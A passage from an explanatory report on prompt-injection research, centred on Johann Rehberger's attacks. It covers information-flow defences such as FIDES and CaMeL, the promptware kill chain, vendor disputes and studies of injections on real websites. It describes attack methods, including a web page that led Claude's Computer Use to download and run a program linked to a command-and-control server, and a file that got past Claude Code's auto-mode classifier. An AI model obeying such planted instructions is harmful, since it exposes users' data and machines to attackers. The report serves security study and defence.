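- Ordinary software runs the program. If the program needs a fact from an email, such as a date, a second model extracts it. This model can't use tools or give instructions to the planner.
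- The software attaches a label to each value, which determines how the program may use it.
- Before every tool call, the software checks the labels against fixed policies and blocks any call that breaks them.

A hostile email can still make the second model extract the wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program. The labels are needed because a wrong value can do harm even in a legitimate step, for instance if the program sends a document to an address the attacker supplied.

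FIDES also tracks whether data is trustworthy and who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for combining data. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner, which can query a separate model about it. For example, the planner can limit that model to a yes or no answer on whether an email contains a meeting request, which leaves almost no room for an injection.

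The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies turned off, and none with them turned on. The policies also prevented some legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
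|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some tasks failed because GPT-4o had trouble with the more complicated design. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other tasks failed because the policies are meant to stop an agent from making a payment after it has read an untrusted file.

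The guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and it depends on correct labels. FIDES would stop an email from triggering a forbidden action, but it would not ensure that the summary was accurate. An instruction in the email could still make the summary come out empty.

### What the guarantees cost in 2026

In the most recent tests, strong protection still comes with heavy token use or fewer completed tasks. In *CapLite* (2026), a November comparison on small language models, CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used about 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CapLite, the new system in the comparison, stopped every attack with 17,100 tokens per task, but completed only about 29% of its tasks under attack. Three less strict systems completed 35% to 41% but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

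*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), from the same month, is more favourable to filters. On newly written test cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. A company might reasonably choose the filter for low-risk work. The results from Nasr and colleagues are a reason for caution if the agent can move money, since a determined attacker would adapt to the filter.

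Costs also vary with the type of agent. For 17 tasks that involved operating a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model fees of $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. CaMeL's planner writes the program before any tool has run, so developers must also describe in advance what each tool's output will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, treats this as a modest one-time task.

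The loss of usefulness may not be permanent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that its policies blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply. Randori, another system in the same tests, had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

None of this refutes Rehberger's claim that prompt injection itself has "no deterministic solution". In CaMeL and FIDES, hostile text can still fool the model that reads it, but developers can guarantee that a fooled model won't take certain actions. This supports his advice to enforce limits outside the model. His claim would mislead developers if they took it to mean that no guarantee is possible.

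Rehberger predicted, without offering a proof, that there might never be a solution. One case in *The LLMbda Calculus* supports his prediction. A user tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, but an attacker has written some of those instructions. Policies that let the agent obey the file also let the attacker direct a payment, while policies that forbid it stop the agent from doing what the user asked. Four independently designed systems left the same few cases unsolved, which the paper interprets as a limit of this whole approach to security.

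## How did audiences, companies and other researchers respond?

There is little direct evidence of how audiences received the talks, and some of it comes from Rehberger himself or from organisers promoting their events. After the Taipei talk in August 2023, he mentioned "lots of follow up questions" in Embrace The Red's *HITCON CMT 2023* (2023). By June 2026, his 37C3 talk had 5,034 views on the Congress's own video site, which offers it in English and in German translation. That count excludes YouTube, where he also posted the talk.

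In *the major players in genai are facing challenges*, Draschner (2024), a viewer who works on generative AI at the German company Comma Soft, highly recommended the 37C3 talk to anyone interested in indirect prompt injection and thanked Rehberger for his work.

At 37C3, someone in the audience asked whether a victim would notice a leak, and at 39C3 someone asked about the vendors' fixes. heise online reports some laughter at 39C3 when the audience learned that Rehberger had written the AgentHopper virus with Gemini's help.

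Black Hat's announcement, published as promotional content in ITSPmagazine's *Black Hat Announces Content Lineup for Black Hat Europe 2024* (2024), lists the London talk first of three highlights from a programme of 41 briefings. On 29 May 2025, Rehberger gave the talk again as an hour-long Black Hat webinar sponsored by the company Knostic. The organisers evidently expected the subject to attract people, but this doesn't show what those people thought of the talk.

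### Recognition from other professionals

Other specialists have mostly praised Rehberger's research rather than his talks. Greshake showed one of Rehberger's Bard demonstrations at Black Hat USA in 2023, before Rehberger gave his Hamburg talk.

Microsoft hosted Rehberger at its BlueHat conference even though he had criticised its products. He later discussed the talk on Microsoft's podcast, in The BlueHat Podcast's *Johann Rehberger on Researching AI & LLM Attacks* (2024). The topics included stricter default settings for AI tools and stronger filters on the tokens a model may output.

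In June 2026 Rehberger gave one of five keynotes at the Stanford conference. Three of the other keynote speakers came from universities and one from Anthropic, while the programme lists Rehberger's affiliation as his blog. The programme also included speakers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose products he had attacked.

Simon Willison has followed the work most closely. By the end of August 2026, he had tagged 19 posts with Rehberger's name, nearly all about blog posts or individual findings. Willison calls him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". In August 2025, Rehberger published a vulnerability report every day in a series titled "The Month of AI Bugs", which Willison described as fantastic and horrifying.

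One of Willison's posts covers the August 2026 attack on Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to decide which commands the agent may run. Rehberger got Claude Code to unpack an archive containing a malicious file, which an ordinary program then loaded in place of a standard file with the same name. He put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

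A reader on the discussion site Lobste.rs pointed out that Claude had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website, so this was not a classic prompt injection. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". Training a model to ignore planted instructions would therefore not prevent it. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running the agent in an isolated environment, which would limit the damage.

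### The promptware kill chain

Rehberger's findings make up a large part of the evidence for a 2026 paper whose authors include the security expert Bruce Schneier. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that the name "prompt injection" now understates the problem, because it covers only the first step of many attacks. They propose the term "promptware" for prompts that act like malicious software, and divide an attack into seven stages:

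- getting the prompt into the application
- overcoming the model's refusals (jailbreaking)
- finding out what the application can reach
- persisting across sessions
- receiving new orders through command and control
- spreading to other systems or users
- causing the final harm, such as data theft.

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases in the paper has all seven. Twelve are Rehberger's, including the Bing Chat leak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack, SpAIware, AgentHopper, and attacks on DeepSeek and the coding agent Devin. Brodt and colleagues cite his blog for most of these and the 39C3 talk for two. They found only two cases in which an attacker kept control of an application through prompts alone. The earlier is the ChatGPT demonstration Rehberger presented at Black Hat Europe.

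The paper reports that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the sample consists of prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers found interesting to build.

The scoring is also debatable. Brodt and colleagues list Anthropic's Computer Use twice, once from Rehberger's 2024 blog post and once from his 39C3 talk, where he repeated the same attack and showed a newer variant. They count three stages for the first entry and four for the second.

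Their review of defences supports Rehberger's emphasis on containment. They found many measures against injection and jailbreaking, but only three against command and control, three against spreading, and none against reconnaissance of the surrounding system. Like Rehberger, they advise developers to assume that an attacker will get in.

Schneier and his co-authors brought the idea to a wider readership in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay published first by Lawfare and then on Schneier on Security. It explains the stages of the kill chain using two attacks by other researchers and does not mention Rehberger.

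### What counts as a vulnerability?

Companies have often disagreed with Rehberger about whether his findings are security flaws. The clearest case is Computer Use, which Anthropic released as a demonstration in October 2024 and which lets Claude operate a desktop computer. Rehberger made a web page with instructions for the computer to download and launch a program. Claude did so, even changing the file's permissions so that it would run, and the program connected the computer to Rehberger's command and control server.

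Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" because, according to Rehberger's 39C3 slides, a disclaimer already highlighted the risk. This is a reasonable position for an experimental tool. Computer Use is partly meant to run programs, and the attack relied on a general weakness of language models that Anthropic had disclosed and could not simply patch. A developer who read the warning could run the tool on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it.

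Rehberger concluded that customers and developers had to protect themselves, and he advised them to restrict the tool's outgoing network connections. Willison acknowledged that Anthropic had specifically warned of this danger, but still found it jarring how easily the attack worked.

By contrast, Anthropic treated the 2025 Claude Code leak as a serious flaw, probably because it bypassed Claude Code's approval step, a safeguard that Anthropic had never promised for Computer Use. On this view, a vulnerability is a failure of a safeguard that the company claims to provide, so a company that promises fewer safeguards has fewer vulnerabilities to fix.

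Rehberger also reported to xAI that its chatbot, Grok, could leak data. Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so an injection could target particular people, as in the Copilot attack. Rehberger answered xAI's questions over several weeks, but the company closed all his reports as "Informational". He published them in December 2024, and Willison commented that xAI did not seem to be taking the problem seriously. xAI's decision is harder to defend than Anthropic's, because other companies had been fixing similar leaks since 2023.

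Google was working to fix data leaks and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity, a coding tool it released in 2025. It listed both as "known issues", so researchers could not claim a reward for reporting them. A company has little reason to pay repeatedly for reports of the same weakness, but the rule also gives researchers less reason to look for new versions of it.

Companies and researchers can also disagree about how much to tell the public. In July 2025, Amazon took only twelve days to fix a flaw in its coding agent, Amazon Q Developer. It published an advisory in October but did not issue a CVE number.

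### "Normalization of deviance"

Rehberger sees a dangerous habit behind many of these decisions. He takes the title of his December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, from Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations ignore a safety rule, get away with it, and gradually come to treat the unsafe practice as normal. This pattern is part of the usual explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

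He argues that AI companies are doing the same when they let a model's unreliable output trigger serious actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or remove human oversight, mistaking a lack of successful attacks for strong security. He made the same complaint at 39C3, saying that the industry increasingly accepts that agents can run any command on a programmer's computer, which would be unthinkable with traditional software.

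This partly answers Anthropic's reasoning about Computer Use. A disclaimer may be enough for an experiment, but it becomes less adequate as similar agents become everyday products for people who have never seen the warning. Auto mode seems to fit the pattern too, because a classifier now makes decisions that a person could have made. Anthropic could fairly reply that an automatic check may be safer than approval requests that people have stopped reading.

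The comparison with Challenger also has limits. Companies that publish a warning are at least open about the danger, and a long period without serious attacks is some evidence that the current risk is modest. Willison shares Rehberger's concern, but he has wondered whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

### Do these attacks happen outside research?

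Three studies from spring 2026 looked for prompt injections on real websites. They found many attempts, but most were crude and few resembled Rehberger's attacks.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published its study in March. The study describes 12 cases, including pages designed to make an AI agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which the company found in December 2025. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the ad.

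The company, which sells protection against indirect injection, concluded that criminals are now actively using it as a weapon. But its evidence is of attempts, and it knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled a working ad checker. It reports that 28.6% of the injections it detected only tried to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% tried to destroy data, but it does not give the total number of injections.

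The most systematic count of prompt injections on web pages is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

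| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the counts by purpose add up to more than the total. Many came from website owners who wanted to keep AI scrapers away. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted only the system prompt and four targeted secrets. Data theft is the main subject of Rehberger's talks, but it was almost absent from this sample.

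The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise four versions of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (about 1.6%). The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that showed the injection was hidden. Some injections failed only because the page was too long for the model to process. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it. The test did not include agents with tools, so it didn't measure how often an injection would lead to a harmful action.

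Google reached a similar conclusion in April, after searching a public archive that stores two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers mostly found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and messages telling AI systems to stay away. They saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers were not yet using them at scale.

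Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a small base. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers are using AI to cut their costs.

Other security companies have since found more deliberate fraud. Forcepoint's examples, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, include attempts at financial fraud and access key theft. Zscaler documented two campaigns, one a payment scam disguised as software documentation and the other an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. The attackers also pushed their sites up the search results to make agents more likely to find them, according to the magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web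 Content Targets AI Agents*.

The sceptics are therefore right that the public web is not yet full of attacks like Rehberger's. But the CISPA and Google studies would miss many such attacks if they occurred. Both teams searched for known phrases, so they could miss an injection with unusual wording. The CISPA team warns that a website could show an injection only to AI agents. Web archives also don't contain private emails or shared documents, which Rehberger used against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Bard and OpenClaw.
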